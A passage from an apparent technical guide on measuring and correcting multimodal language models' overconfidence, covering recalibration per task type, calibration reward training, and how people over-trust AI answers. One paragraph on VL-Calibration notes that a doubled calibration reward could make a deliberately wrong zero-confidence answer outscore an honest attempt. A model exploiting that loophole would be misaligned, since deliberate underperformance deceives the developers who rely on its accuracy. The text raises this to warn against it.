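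| Confidence in a fixed answer stays the same with an unrelated picture | The stated number doesn't depend on the picture |
| Confidence is more uniform after reward training than before | The training contributed |

Comparing the two training stages is the hardest comparison to interpret, because training also changes accuracy. The tester should therefore compare b, the share of a change in accuracy that shows up in confidence, instead of average confidence. She should also check that the earlier version can follow the confidence prompt. If it often fails to give a number, the answers that do include one may not be comparable with the later version's answers.

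Even if a closed model doesn't provide token probabilities, an evaluator can still compare its answers on pictures with its answers on equally hard text, and can swap in unrelated pictures. The evaluator can also add the option "the image is too unclear to decide". If the model chooses that option for unreadable pictures but answers with 95% confidence when the option is absent, it can detect that the pictures are unreadable, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect this.

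## Correcting confidence for each task type

Recalibration replaces the confidence a model states with its observed accuracy on earlier answers given at that confidence. If a model has been right on 60% of the answers it gave at 95% confidence, recalibration treats its next "95%" as 60%. This requires only past replies and a record of which were right, so it works on closed models and even when nobody knows why the stated confidence is wrong.

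### One correction for everything, or one for each task type

The invented model from the section on scoring gave a confidence of 0.95 on 80 answers and 0.85 on 20 in each of its two sets. Across both sets, it was right on 123 of the 160 answers at 0.95 and 25 of the 40 at 0.85, so a pooled correction maps 0.95 to 0.77 and 0.85 to 0.63.

| Invented example | Text | Visual-spatial | All 200 pooled |
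|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Mean confidence as stated | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mean confidence after the pooled correction | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| ECE as stated | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| ECE after the pooled correction | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| ECE after separate corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pooled ECE falls to zero, but only because two errors cancel. The text answers are now underconfident by 20 points and the visual-spatial answers overconfident by 20. The text answers were well calibrated before the correction, which worsened their Brier score from 0.05 to 0.09.

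Correcting each task type separately removes both errors, at least on the answers the tester used to fit the corrections. On text, a stated confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.96, and 0.85 stays the same. On visual-spatial questions, 0.95 becomes 0.58, and 0.85 becomes 0.40.

Neither correction changes the order of the answers within a task type, so AUROC stays at 0.66 on text and 0.56 on visual-spatial questions. Separate corrections do change the order between the two types by giving every text answer higher confidence than every visual-spatial one, which raises AUROC over all 200 answers from 0.56 to 0.79. A user could then tell from the confidence alone that the visual-spatial answers need more checking, but not which of them are wrong.

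A pooled correction can do more damage than in this example. The small text model in the tutorial *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* needed opposite changes for different groups of questions, so a single correction raised its pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. A separate correction for each group lowered pooled ECE to 0.039.

### Ways to fit a correction

The corrections in the invented example use binning, which replaces each confidence value with the accuracy of the answers in its bin. Binning can fit any pattern, but each bin needs enough answers to estimate its accuracy reliably.

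Temperature scaling needs fewer answers because it fits a single number, T. With a multiple-choice question, it divides the model's score for every option by T before turning the scores into probabilities. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them further apart. For a stated confidence c, where no option scores are available, the tester can apply the same idea to the log odds:

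log odds of corrected confidence = ln(c / (1 − c)) / T

With T = 2, for example, 90% becomes 75%.

Temperature scaling in this form cannot move a stated confidence from above 50% to below it, because dividing the log odds by a positive number never changes their sign. This is a serious weakness for hard visual tasks, where accuracy can fall below 50%. On the invented visual-spatial questions, the best-fitting T is about 13, which turns 0.95 into 0.56 and 0.85 into 0.53. The model was right on 58% of the answers it gave at 0.95, which is close to the corrected confidence, but on only 40% of the answers it gave at 0.85.

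This limit probably explains a result in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026). On a dataset about emotional arousal in texts, the stated confidence of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had an ECE of 0.464, and temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.398. The Brier score after scaling was 0.248, almost the same as the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% every time.

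On the same answers, Platt scaling brought ECE down to 0.020. It fits two numbers:

log odds of corrected confidence = a × ln(c / (1 − c)) + b

The added constant b can raise or lower the confidence of every answer, so confidence can cross 50%. With a = 0.585 and b = −1.42, Platt scaling turns 0.95 into 0.575 and 0.85 into 0.40, which matches the invented visual-spatial results exactly. Isotonic regression, which fits steps that never go down as stated confidence goes up, did as well as Platt scaling on the DeepSeek model, with an ECE of 0.019.

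### Why the test needs new questions

Testing a correction on the answers used to fit it can make it look better than it is. When *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* fitted binning and isotonic regression to each group of questions, both had an average ECE of zero on those answers. On answers left out of the fitting, the averages were 0.076 for binning and 0.074 for isotonic regression. Temperature scaling has less freedom to fit noise, and its ECE rose only from 0.074 on the answers used for fitting to 0.078 on those left out.

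In the invented example, the correction from 0.85 to 0.40 is based on 20 answers, 8 of them right, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. If the tester ran the same model on another 100 questions of each kind, the separate corrections would still leave an ECE of about 0.04 on text and 0.07 on visual-spatial questions, because both the old and the new accuracies contain sampling error.

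If she can't get a second labelled set, she can use cross-fitting. She splits the labelled answers into five parts, fits the correction on four, and applies it to the fifth. She repeats this until each part has been corrected using a fit to the other four. Answers to questions about the same image should stay in the same part.

Random splits still overstate the benefit of the correction, because the questions used for fitting and testing come from the same source. The tutorial's data came from seven test sets. With random splits, separate temperatures reduced the average ECE across groups from 0.143 to 0.073. When the researchers fitted the temperatures on six sets and tested them on the seventh, the average fell only to 0.099, and ECE rose on two of the seven sets. Separate temperatures helped 31 of 33 versions of the model with random splits, but only 21 with a whole set held out. Another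 language model wrote and labelled all the questions, so real data could give different results.

The tutorial also measured how many labelled answers each method needs. Temperature scaling was close to its best with 10 answers per group. Platt scaling needed about 20 for a substantial improvement, binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 40 or more answers per group, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling. These figures are rough and come from one small model, but they suggest that a few dozen labelled answers per task type are enough to start with.

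### The wrong task type, or a new model

To correct confidence separately for each task type, the software must know which type of question the model is answering. If the software in the invented example treats a visual-spatial answer as text, it changes a stated confidence of 0.95 to 0.96, although the model is right on only 58% of such answers. If it treats a text answer as visual-spatial, it lowers the confidence to 0.58, although the answer is reliable. Averaged over all answers at both confidence levels, the corrected confidence is 40 points too high for misclassified visual-spatial answers and 40 points too low for misclassified text answers. If the software misclassifies one visual-spatial question in ten, the average confidence across all visual-spatial questions is 4 points too high.

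The presence of an image is a poor way to define the task type, even though it is easy to detect. Models read screenshots of text well, so a screenshot of a contract may belong with the text questions. The tester should define types by features the software can detect without the right answer, and should use the same software to sort the questions in the fitting data, so that those data include the same sorting errors. A question that fits no type has no valid correction, and presenting the model's raw confidence as corrected would mislead the user.

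A correction also stops being valid when the model changes. Suppose an update raises visual-spatial accuracy from 54% to 80%, but the model still states confidences of 0.95 and 0.85. The old correction still gives an average of 54%, which is 26 points too low, so users will waste time checking correct answers. If the new version states 0.99, a correction by binning may have no corrected value for it.

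Changing the prompt, the reasoning setting or the tools can make a correction inaccurate, just as a model update can. Claude Opus 5 did so much better on *VIALS* with code for measuring images that a correction fitted without tools would set its confidence far too low when it has them. The tester should keep a set of labelled questions of each type and run it again after any such change. With 100 fresh questions and accuracy near 50%, a difference of up to about 14 points could be due to chance.

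A temperature that suits one set of questions may not suit another, even for the same model. Laya, the model in the tutorial, came with a stored temperature for questions with eleven or more options, which the software applied as 0.5, sharpening the probabilities. On the tutorial's questions, the best total temperature was between about 1.1 and 2.1, depending on how the researchers handled rounded probabilities. The built-in correction therefore raised confidence on those questions when it should have lowered it, though it may have suited the data Laya's developers used.

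### Calibration within groups

Two corrections, one for text and one for visual-spatial tasks, may not be enough. Suppose 40 of the 100 invented visual-spatial questions have readable labels in the image. The model gets 34 of those right (85%) but only 20 of the other 60 (33%). If it used its two confidence values in the same proportions on both kinds of question, its average confidence after the visual-spatial correction is 54% on each kind. The model is then underconfident by 31 percentage points on the questions with labels and overconfident by 21 on the others.

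The formal requirement that rules this out is multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced to prevent predictions from being accurate on average but wrong for particular groups of people. Applied to a model's answers, it means that for every group g on a chosen list and every confidence value c:

share of right answers among those in g with confidence c ≈ c

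Ordinary calibration requires this only for all answers together. The groups can overlap, so a question about a labelled chart in a medical paper could belong to "image", "readable text" and "medicine", and the condition has to hold in all three. One way to meet it is to find a group and a confidence value with a clear gap between confidence and accuracy, then shift the confidence of those answers by the size of the gap. Each shift can open a gap in an overlapping group, so the process repeats until no large gap is left.

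*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) found such gaps in LLaMA-65B, which looked well calibrated on MMLU's 57 subjects combined because overconfidence in some subjects cancelled underconfidence in others. In the tutorial's largest group, where all questions had the same type and number of options, the model was underconfident by 22 points on Japanese text and overconfident by 15 on Arabic. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, a correction that uses only the confidence score can't distinguish between two answers that have the same score but different reliability.

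*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) calls full multicalibration practically infeasible when a prediction has more than a few possible classes. That matters little here, because the only possible outcomes are right and wrong. It would matter for calibrating the probability of every option in a ten-option question.

Choosing the groups is harder. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) starts with a list of groups and adds others drawn from the reasoning a model shows with its answer. For comparing text and visual-spatial tasks, a reasonable list would group questions by whether they use text or images, whether they are spatial, and whether the image contains readable text. Each group needs enough labelled answers, because with a long list and few answers per group, the correction would mostly fit noise.

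### Adding a second signal

Recalibration works on images as well as text. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight multimodal models on questions about radiology images. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042. Measured with equal numbers of answers in each bin, ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.100, so the first result somewhat overstates the improvement.

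AUROC didn't move, as expected. To improve it, Byun and colleagues added a score for how likely it was that the model's answer had no basis in the image. They sampled ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy, and calculated the score from how the meanings of the answers varied between and within the two sets. They then fitted a version of Platt scaling with two inputs:

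corrected confidence = σ(a × confidence + b × image score + d)

The function σ turns log odds into a probability. In all 160 fits, b was zero or negative, so a worse image score never raised the corrected confidence. Two answers with the same stated confidence can now get different corrected values.

On open-ended questions, this method raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.614 to 0.742 for InternVL3-8B and from 0.710 to 0.771 for Qwen3-VL-8B. On closed questions, such as those with yes-or-no answers, the gains were small, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B got slightly worse. A signal from the model's own option scores worked better there, but it requires access to those scores. The method needs 20 extra answers per question but few labels. Often 10 to 50 labels were enough to improve AUROC, and results settled at around 100 to 200.

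### Asking the model about the image first

A tester with no labelled answers can try to bring the model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy by changing the prompt. Xuan and colleagues tested a two-turn method. In the first turn, the model describes the image in detail and states its confidence in the description. In the second, it answers the question and states its confidence in the answer, taking the description and its first rating into account.

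They tried this on the image versions of the IsoBench problems and compared it with three other prompts. With the standard prompt, the model gave its reasoning, an answer and a confidence in one turn. With the second, it gave several guesses with a probability for each, and they kept the guess with the highest probability. With the third, called self-reflection, the model answered in one turn and rated its answer in the next.

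| ECE on IsoBench images | Standard | Several guesses | Self-reflection | Image first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.467 | 0.462 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.431 | 0.447 | 0.402 | 0.365 |
| InternVL3 78B | 0.412 | 0.369 | 0.397 | 0.331 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | 0.364 | 0.356 | 0.370 | 0.315 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.089 | 0.095 |

Asking about the image first gave the lowest ECE for four of the five models. For o4-mini, self-reflection was slightly better. Asking about the image first also raised accuracy by 3.3 points for Qwen2.5-VL 72B and by about 2 points for the other two models without special training in reasoning. Accuracy stayed the same for Skywork-R1V2 and fell by 0.7 points for o4-mini.

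The improvement is consistent but small relative to the calibration error. If InternVL3 was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell from about 95% to 89%, while its accuracy rose to only 56%. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the gain in accuracy is half as large as the fall in ECE, so its confidence fell by only about 3 points. No other prompt has the model describe the image in a separate turn without rating the description, so the comparison can't show whether the first rating helps.

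Results on medical images were similar. In tests by Byun and colleagues, asking for several guesses was the only prompt change that clearly helped, but it left an ECE of 0.356 on open-ended questions, compared with 0.042 after Platt scaling.

Another approach is to put solved examples in the prompt. *Confidence and Correctness Are Indistinguishable to a Prompted Model on Multimodal Geometry* (ICML 2026) tested this in a four-round loop on geometry problems with diagrams, running the loop twice each with Claude Haiku and Pixtral-12B. In one version, the prompt carried forward the examples in which the model had been most confident, and in the other, the examples it had answered correctly.

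The choice of examples made no detectable difference to accuracy, calibration, confidence on wrong answers or how often the models declined to answer. The choice of model made a much larger difference to confidence on wrong answers, which averaged 0.70 for Claude Haiku and 0.94 for Pixtral, although the two were almost equally accurate. Examples known to be correct never reduced this confidence, which makes some sense because they contain no information about where the model fails. For someone who can't retrain a model, choosing a different one may help more than choosing different examples.

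### Training with a reward for calibration

Developers and anyone with an open-weight model can change how the model produces its confidence. The usual starting point is a method for text models called RLCR, which *VL-Calibration* extends to images. The model answers a question and states a confidence, and training makes responses with a high reward more likely. The reward is:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

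The second term is the Brier score for a single answer, where the outcome is again 1 or 0. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.24 if it states 95%. When it states its true chance p, its average reward is p², so being right more often also raises the reward.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* showed that calibration training can work well on text. *ConfTuner* uses the Brier score to directly train the probabilities a model gives to candidate confidence numbers. It does not use trial answers and rewards.

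For images, *VL-Calibration*, from April 2026, trains a model to give two confidence scores instead of one, in these steps:

1. The model describes the image, reasons from the description and answers. It rates the description and the reasoning separately from 0 to 10, which the method rescales to run from 0 to 1.
2. The method combines the two ratings, v and r, into an overall confidence of 2vr / (v + r), the harmonic mean. This stays low if either rating is low. Ratings of 0.2 and 1.0 give 0.33, while an ordinary average would give 0.6.
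3. The overall confidence earns a reward based on the Brier score, as in RLCR but with double weight.
4. The rating of the description needs its own target, and nobody has marked the descriptions right or wrong. The method estimates one by hiding a random 80% of the image and measuring how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. The estimate also rises if the model had few likely alternatives for each word.
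5. The further the rating of the description is from this estimate, the lower the reward.
6. When a response earns less than the model's other attempts at the same question, words in the description with little support from the image count up to 10% more against it, and well-supported words up to 10% less.

Suppose the model gets a question wrong and the estimate for its description is 0.3. If it gave both its description and its reasoning a confidence of 0.9, its total reward is −1.76. If it gave the description 0.3 instead, its overall confidence is 0.45 and its total reward is −0.41, so training favours the second response.

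The researchers trained several models on 12,000 visual reasoning questions. These are the averages for Qwen3-VL-4B over 13 benchmarks:

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR, one confidence score | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two scores, no reward for the visual one | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Two scores, with the visual reward | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
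| Full method | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Reward training of any kind produces most of the improvement. Asking for two scores has no effect by itself, but rewarding the visual score improves both calibration and discrimination. Part of the fall in ECE comes from higher accuracy. Mean confidence before training was at most about 94%, so the rise in accuracy alone would have cut overconfidence to 21 points or less. The rise in AUROC is more important, because recalibration can't produce it.

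Removing the images from one benchmark lowered average confidence from 0.93 to 0.70 in the original model, from 0.94 to 0.53 after RLCR, and from 0.83 to 0.22 after the full method. The fully trained model's confidence is therefore much more sensitive to missing images.

The method has two weaknesses. First, its estimate for each description is relative to the other descriptions in the same training batch, so the estimates average about 0.5 however many descriptions are correct. A visual rating of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of such descriptions are right. Second, doubling the weight on calibration can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt on hard questions. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.12 on that part of the reward if it tries and reports its confidence honestly, but zero if it gives a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence.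 Accuracy rose on every benchmark, so training evidently didn't produce this behavior, but anyone who reuses the method should monitor accuracy on the hardest questions.

Calibration also didn't transfer equally well to all benchmarks. ECE was 0.026 on unused questions from the same collection as the training data, but 0.203 on a set of logic puzzles and 0.335 on MMMU-Pro, where RLCR did about as well. Every benchmark included images, so the results don't show how the training affected confidence on text-only tasks.

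### Better numbers that depend less on the reasoning

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues raised a different objection. They measured a model's confidence with and without access to its own description, reasoning and answer. Showing the response to the original Qwen3-VL-4B raised its confidence by an average of 4.3 points, but after VL-Calibration training it lowered confidence by 1.2 points. In the 8-billion-parameter version, showing the response raised confidence by 7.9 points before training and lowered it by 1.8 points afterward.

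After training, replacing the 4-billion-parameter model's description with a different one hardly changed its ratings in 82–90% of comparisons, up from about 40% before training. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the trained model gives two ratings and needed a different replacement procedure. The increase was much smaller for the larger model, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could get a low ECE by learning how often it is right at each level of difficulty, without checking individual answers. The AUROC of 0.763 shows that the trained model does more than state one confidence figure per benchmark. But the model could still see the image, as in their other tests, and the question and image alone may be enough to tell an easy problem from a hard one.

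This objection matters little to a user who wants to know how often answers given at 80% confidence are right, as long as the questions stay similar. It matters more when a model makes an unusual mistake on an easy question, because its confidence may reflect how easy the question looks. It also makes transfer to new tasks less certain, because how hard a question looks may not match how hard it is in those tasks.

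Some training methods target the image more directly. *Linking Perception Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (Yang et al., 2026) describes one that uses pairs of original and noisy images. The paper also uses the resulting confidence to decide when the model should check an answer again, and reports gains of 8.8% across four benchmarks.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Data needed | Better ranking within a task type? | New task types |
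|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binning, Platt scaling or isotonic regression for each type | Replies only | About 20 to 80 labelled answers per type | No | Needs new labelled answers |
| Temperature scaling for each type | Option probabilities, or stated confidence if accuracy is above 50% | About 10 labelled answers per type | Little or none | Needs new labelled answers |
| Platt scaling with an image score | Replies only, with 20 extra answers per question | About 100 to 200 labelled answers | Yes, mainly on open-ended questions | Held up across three sets of medical images |
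| Asking about the image first | Replies only, with an extra turn | None, except to check that it works | Not shown | Helped on most subjects in IsoBench |
| Reward training with one score | The model's weights | 12,000 questions with answers in the test above | Yes | Average ECE of 0.167 over 13 benchmarks |
| Reward training with two scores | The model's weights, and 240 to 1,900 GPU hours | The same 12,000 questions | Yes | ECE from 0.017 to 0.335 |

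A tester can combine these methods. After training a model or changing its prompt, the tester should still fit a correction for each task type, because a model with an average ECE of 0.098 can have an ECE of 0.335 on one kind of question. Any correction fitted before the change no longer applies. If a model's AUROC on visual-spatial questions is close to 0.5, recalibration will give nearly all of its answers there the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy on those questions. That confidence is calibrated, and it may be low enough to show that the model shouldn't do the task alone.

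## Deciding when to rely on an answer

Most people who use a language model have no labelled questions to test it with and no corrected confidence figures. They get a fluent answer, perhaps with "95%" beside it, and have to decide whether to use it, check it or do the work themselves. In experiments, people often accept answers they should have doubted, and they feel more confident with an AI system's help even when it is wrong.

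### Accepting wrong answers

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer any question, and some could also get advice from an AI model.

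In the second experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%. Across all groups with no money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. If those ratings are read as percentages, people without the AI were well calibrated, since they got 28% right, but people with it were overconfident by about 66 points, since they got 10% right.

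Because following good advice is sensible, the researchers deliberately chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. The results therefore measure how much people rely on an AI answer, not how much harm AI advice typically does. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one. It is also unknown whether people would decline so rarely if the advice were usually right. The model received only typed questions, so the experiments don't show how people treat a model's reading of a picture they can see for themselves.

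The group with the AI's advice answered more questions than the group without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right.

Financial stakes reduced reliance on the AI only slightly. In the fourth experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. With these stakes, people who had the AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without stakes, and declined 8% of the questions, compared with 2%. People without the AI declined 41%. Based on the average results, someone with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and someone without it would lose about 3 cents.

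In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, much as AI summaries do above search results. When no money was at stake, people who saw the advice declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people who didn't see it. Users can therefore be influenced by an AI answer they didn't ask for.

### Why people trust too much

People may overestimate an AI system's confidence before it has stated any. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had participants watch "another person" or a "robot" choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rate how confident the chooser seemed. The same statistical rules generated both sets of choices and response times, yet the ratings averaged 54 out of 100 for the robot and 46 for the person. In another experiment, people changed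 their own choices more often when advised by an algorithm than when advised by a person.

The gap was smaller on general-knowledge questions (63 against 59) and disappeared overall when the task was to name the emotion on a face. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that people expect machines to be good at some tasks, including visual detection, and attribute confidence accordingly. That expectation could be badly wrong for a multimodal model given an image of a gel. But none of the agents in these experiments was a chatbot, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

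An answer's explanation can also mislead. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.60, while the models' internal confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people trust an answer more but didn't help them spot errors.

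When the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer, people's estimates became better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Participants had chosen the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Recognising that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find the right one. The questions were all text, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old.

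A user who has seen a model do well on text may expect it to do well on pictures too. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied this kind of generalisation between text tasks. It collected 18,972 judgements in which participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. When they did, they could be wrong. For example, people who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more optimistic about a basic arithmetic question, but Llama-2 70B got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong.

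Vafa and colleagues then used a statistical model of these judgements to score how well people's expectations would match the results of eight language models. When right and wrong answers had equal weight, GPT-4 scored highest. When wrong answers were weighted heavily enough to suit someone who needs to be 99% sure, it scored lowest, though the range was narrow (0.379 to 0.392). A more capable model can therefore be riskier in careful work if its successes lead people to use it where it fails. The study didn't test generalisation from text to images, but a biologist who has just seen a model summarise her lab report perfectly could easily make the same mistake and trust its reading of the gel image.

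People sometimes rely on AI too little. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 participants worked with seven artificial advisers and made less use of the advice than they could have. Ignoring good answers wastes time, so telling users to trust models less would be poor advice for tasks a model does well.

### When a check is worth its cost

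A user can weigh the risk of accepting a wrong answer against the effort of checking a right one. She should check an answer if:

probability that the answer is wrong × cost of a missed error > cost of a check

The effort of checking an answer and the harm from a missed error have to be measured in the same unit, such as minutes or money. For the invented model that answered 100 text and 100 visual-spatial questions, suppose that a check takes 1 minute, a missed error wastes 10 minutes, and checks catch every error. Checking is then worthwhile when an answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

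If the user takes the model's stated confidence literally, she accepts the answers at 0.95 and checks those at 0.85. On text, she makes 20 checks and misses 3 errors, for a total loss of 20 + 30 = 50. On the visual-spatial questions, she also makes 20 checks but misses 34 errors, for a total loss of 20 + 340 = 360. Checking every answer would give a loss of 100 on either set.

| Policy | Cost on text | Cost on visual-spatial | Total |
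|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 60 | 460 | 520 |
| Accept 0.95, check 0.85 | 50 | 360 | 410 |
| Check everything | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Accept 0.95 on text, check the rest | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The last policy has the lowest total cost, and she would choose it if she knew the model's accuracy on each task type. Among the visual-spatial answers, 42.5% of those with a stated confidence of 0.95 are wrong, as are 60% of those at 0.85, so she needs to check them all. If she applied a correction fitted to both task types together, all 200 answers would appear to have more than a 10% chance of being wrong, and she would check every one at a total cost of 200. Correcting each task type separately would lower that cost by 50.

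Vafa and colleagues use an equivalent rule, in which a person relies on a model if she thinks its chance of being right is at least α / (1 + α), where α is the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. In the example, accepting a right answer avoids the loss of 1 from checking. Accepting a wrong answer avoids the same loss but adds a loss of 10, for a net loss of 9. α is therefore 9, and the threshold is 0.9, or a 10% chance of error.

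The threshold for checking an answer depends heavily on how bad a missed error is compared with the effort of checking. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a check, any answer with more than a 1% chance of being wrong needs a check, including the text answers at 0.95 confidence, of which 3.75% are wrong. If it is only twice as bad, as might be the case when sorting holiday photographs, the threshold is 50%, and the user can accept the visual-spatial answers at 0.95 even though 34 of the 80 are wrong.

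The example also has too few answers to settle every case. For text answers with a stated confidence of 0.85, the plausible error rate ranges from 5% to 36%, so it could be above or below the 10% threshold. For visual-spatial answers at 0.95, the range is 32% to 53%, so checking them is clearly right.

Checks miss some errors, so the user can multiply the left side of the rule by the share of errors her checks catch. If they catch only half, the expected saving from checking a text answer at 0.85 is 0.15 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.75, which is less than the cost of the check. For a visual-spatial answer at 0.95, the saving is about 2.1, so checking is still worthwhile. This assumes that a check never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, which wasn't true of the participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. People who know little about a subject may do better to ask someone else than to overrule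 the model themselves.

Checking an answer can also take as long as doing the task. If the biologist has to compare all the bands herself to confirm which is darkest, she may as well answer that question without the model.

### Keeping a record for each task type

Someone with no test set can use her own work to estimate how often the model is wrong. Each time she checks an answer, she can write down the type of task, the model's version and stated confidence, and whether the answer was right. Reasonable task types would be ordinary text, spatial problems described in words, images containing readable text, and other images.

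*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) supports keeping such a record. In the study, people tried to separate truth from lies in transcripts of a game show, with advice from an AI system. When the system was poor and people didn't know it, they did worse than they would have done alone. Their performance recovered when the researchers told them how effective the system was. A user's own record gives her similar information, though from far fewer answers. The results from Vafa and colleagues are a reason to keep a separate record for each task, because a good record on one may be a poor guide to another.

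A written record is also safer than an impression. In one of Colombatto and Fleming's experiments, participants watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both then became 65% accurate, but participants still rated the first as more confident (59 against 55). People learn from what they observe, but their impressions can persist after performance changes, so the user should start a new count after a model update.

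A short record can show that a task type needs checking. If 6 of the first 20 answers about unlabelled images are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 15% and 52%, which is above the 10% threshold in the example. It takes more answers to show that checks are unnecessary. If a user has found no errors in n answers, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. She would need about 30 right answers in a row to be fairly sure that the error rate is below 10%, and about 300 to be fairly sure that it is below 1%.

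These estimates assume that she picks the answers to check at random. If she checks only the ones that look odd, she will probably find a higher share of errors than the model makes overall. If she records only the errors that later cause trouble, she will miss many. While she is building the record, it is simplest to check every answer of a new type. Once she starts accepting answers, she should still check perhaps one in ten at random, because otherwise she won't notice if the model gets worse.

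A user who records the model's stated confidence can find out whether to use it. If, on some type of image, the model is wrong as often when it states 95% confidence as when it states 80%, she can ignore its stated confidence for that type and go by the error rate.

### Supplying text and checking the picture

The user can also lower the chance of error by giving the model a text version of an image where one exists, such as the table behind a chart, the sequence file behind a plasmid map or the list of moves behind a picture of a chessboard. In tests on matched tasks, most models did better with text than with images. She can use the record to check whether this helps with her model and material.

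The text version of a chart should come from the original source. If the model transcribes the chart itself, the transcript will contain any errors it made in reading the chart, and every later answer based on the transcript may repeat them. A transcript is still useful if the user compares it with the chart first, since correcting one list of numbers may be quicker than checking ten conclusions drawn from it. A gel has no existing text version, but image-analysis software can measure how dark each band is and produce a table.

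When content has no adequate text version, the user should check positions, counts and directions herself, such as which lane a band is in, how many cells are in a field or which way an arrow points. The errors on *VIALS* and ActiveVision suggest models often misread such details. Those benchmarks don't measure how well users catch the errors, but people's high scores on ActiveVision suggest the details are often easy to verify.

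A check of this kind works best if it is independent of the model's answer, which means counting the cells and writing down the number before reading the model's count. Experiments on advice indirectly support this order. In Colombatto and Fleming's experiment, participants made their own choice first. When the advice then disagreed, they switched only about 30% of the time, and they were more likely to switch if their first choice was wrong. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, where people could see the advice before answering, most of them stopped declining questions they couldn't answer. The tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that the order of the steps caused the difference, but writing down a number first takes almost no effort.

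In a long answer, the user can first check the details that the conclusion depends on. If a model recommends a treatment because a graph rises after week six, she should find week six on the graph and check that the line rises after it before reviewing the written explanation.

### Asking the model to double-check

The easiest check is to ask the model, "Are you sure?" Cash and colleagues raise the possibility that telling a chatbot to reconsider affects how it judges its own answers. But a confirmation is useful only if the model confirms right answers more often than wrong ones.

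In the invented example, the model gives 80 visual-spatial answers with 0.95 confidence, of which 46 are right and 34 are wrong. Suppose the user asks it to double-check, and it confirms 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The confirmed answers then include about 44 right and 31 wrong, so 59% are right, compared with 57.5% before. The user has learned almost nothing, although reading "I have checked and the answer is correct" may make her feel much surer.

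If the model confirms only 40% of its wrong answers, 24% of the confirmed answers are still wrong. That is an improvement, but at the costs in the example she would still have to check them all. To bring the share of wrong answers below 10%, the model would have to withdraw at least 86% of its wrong answers while keeping nearly all its right ones. She can find out how close it comes by recording, before she checks each answer, whether the model confirmed it.

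Like repeated sampling, asking the model to check its answer is least likely to help when it has misread the image or learned something false in training, because the cause of the error is still there. If the check happens in the same conversation, the model may also be biased towards its earlier answer. Checking is more likely to catch an error in arithmetic or logic, where the text already contains all the information needed.

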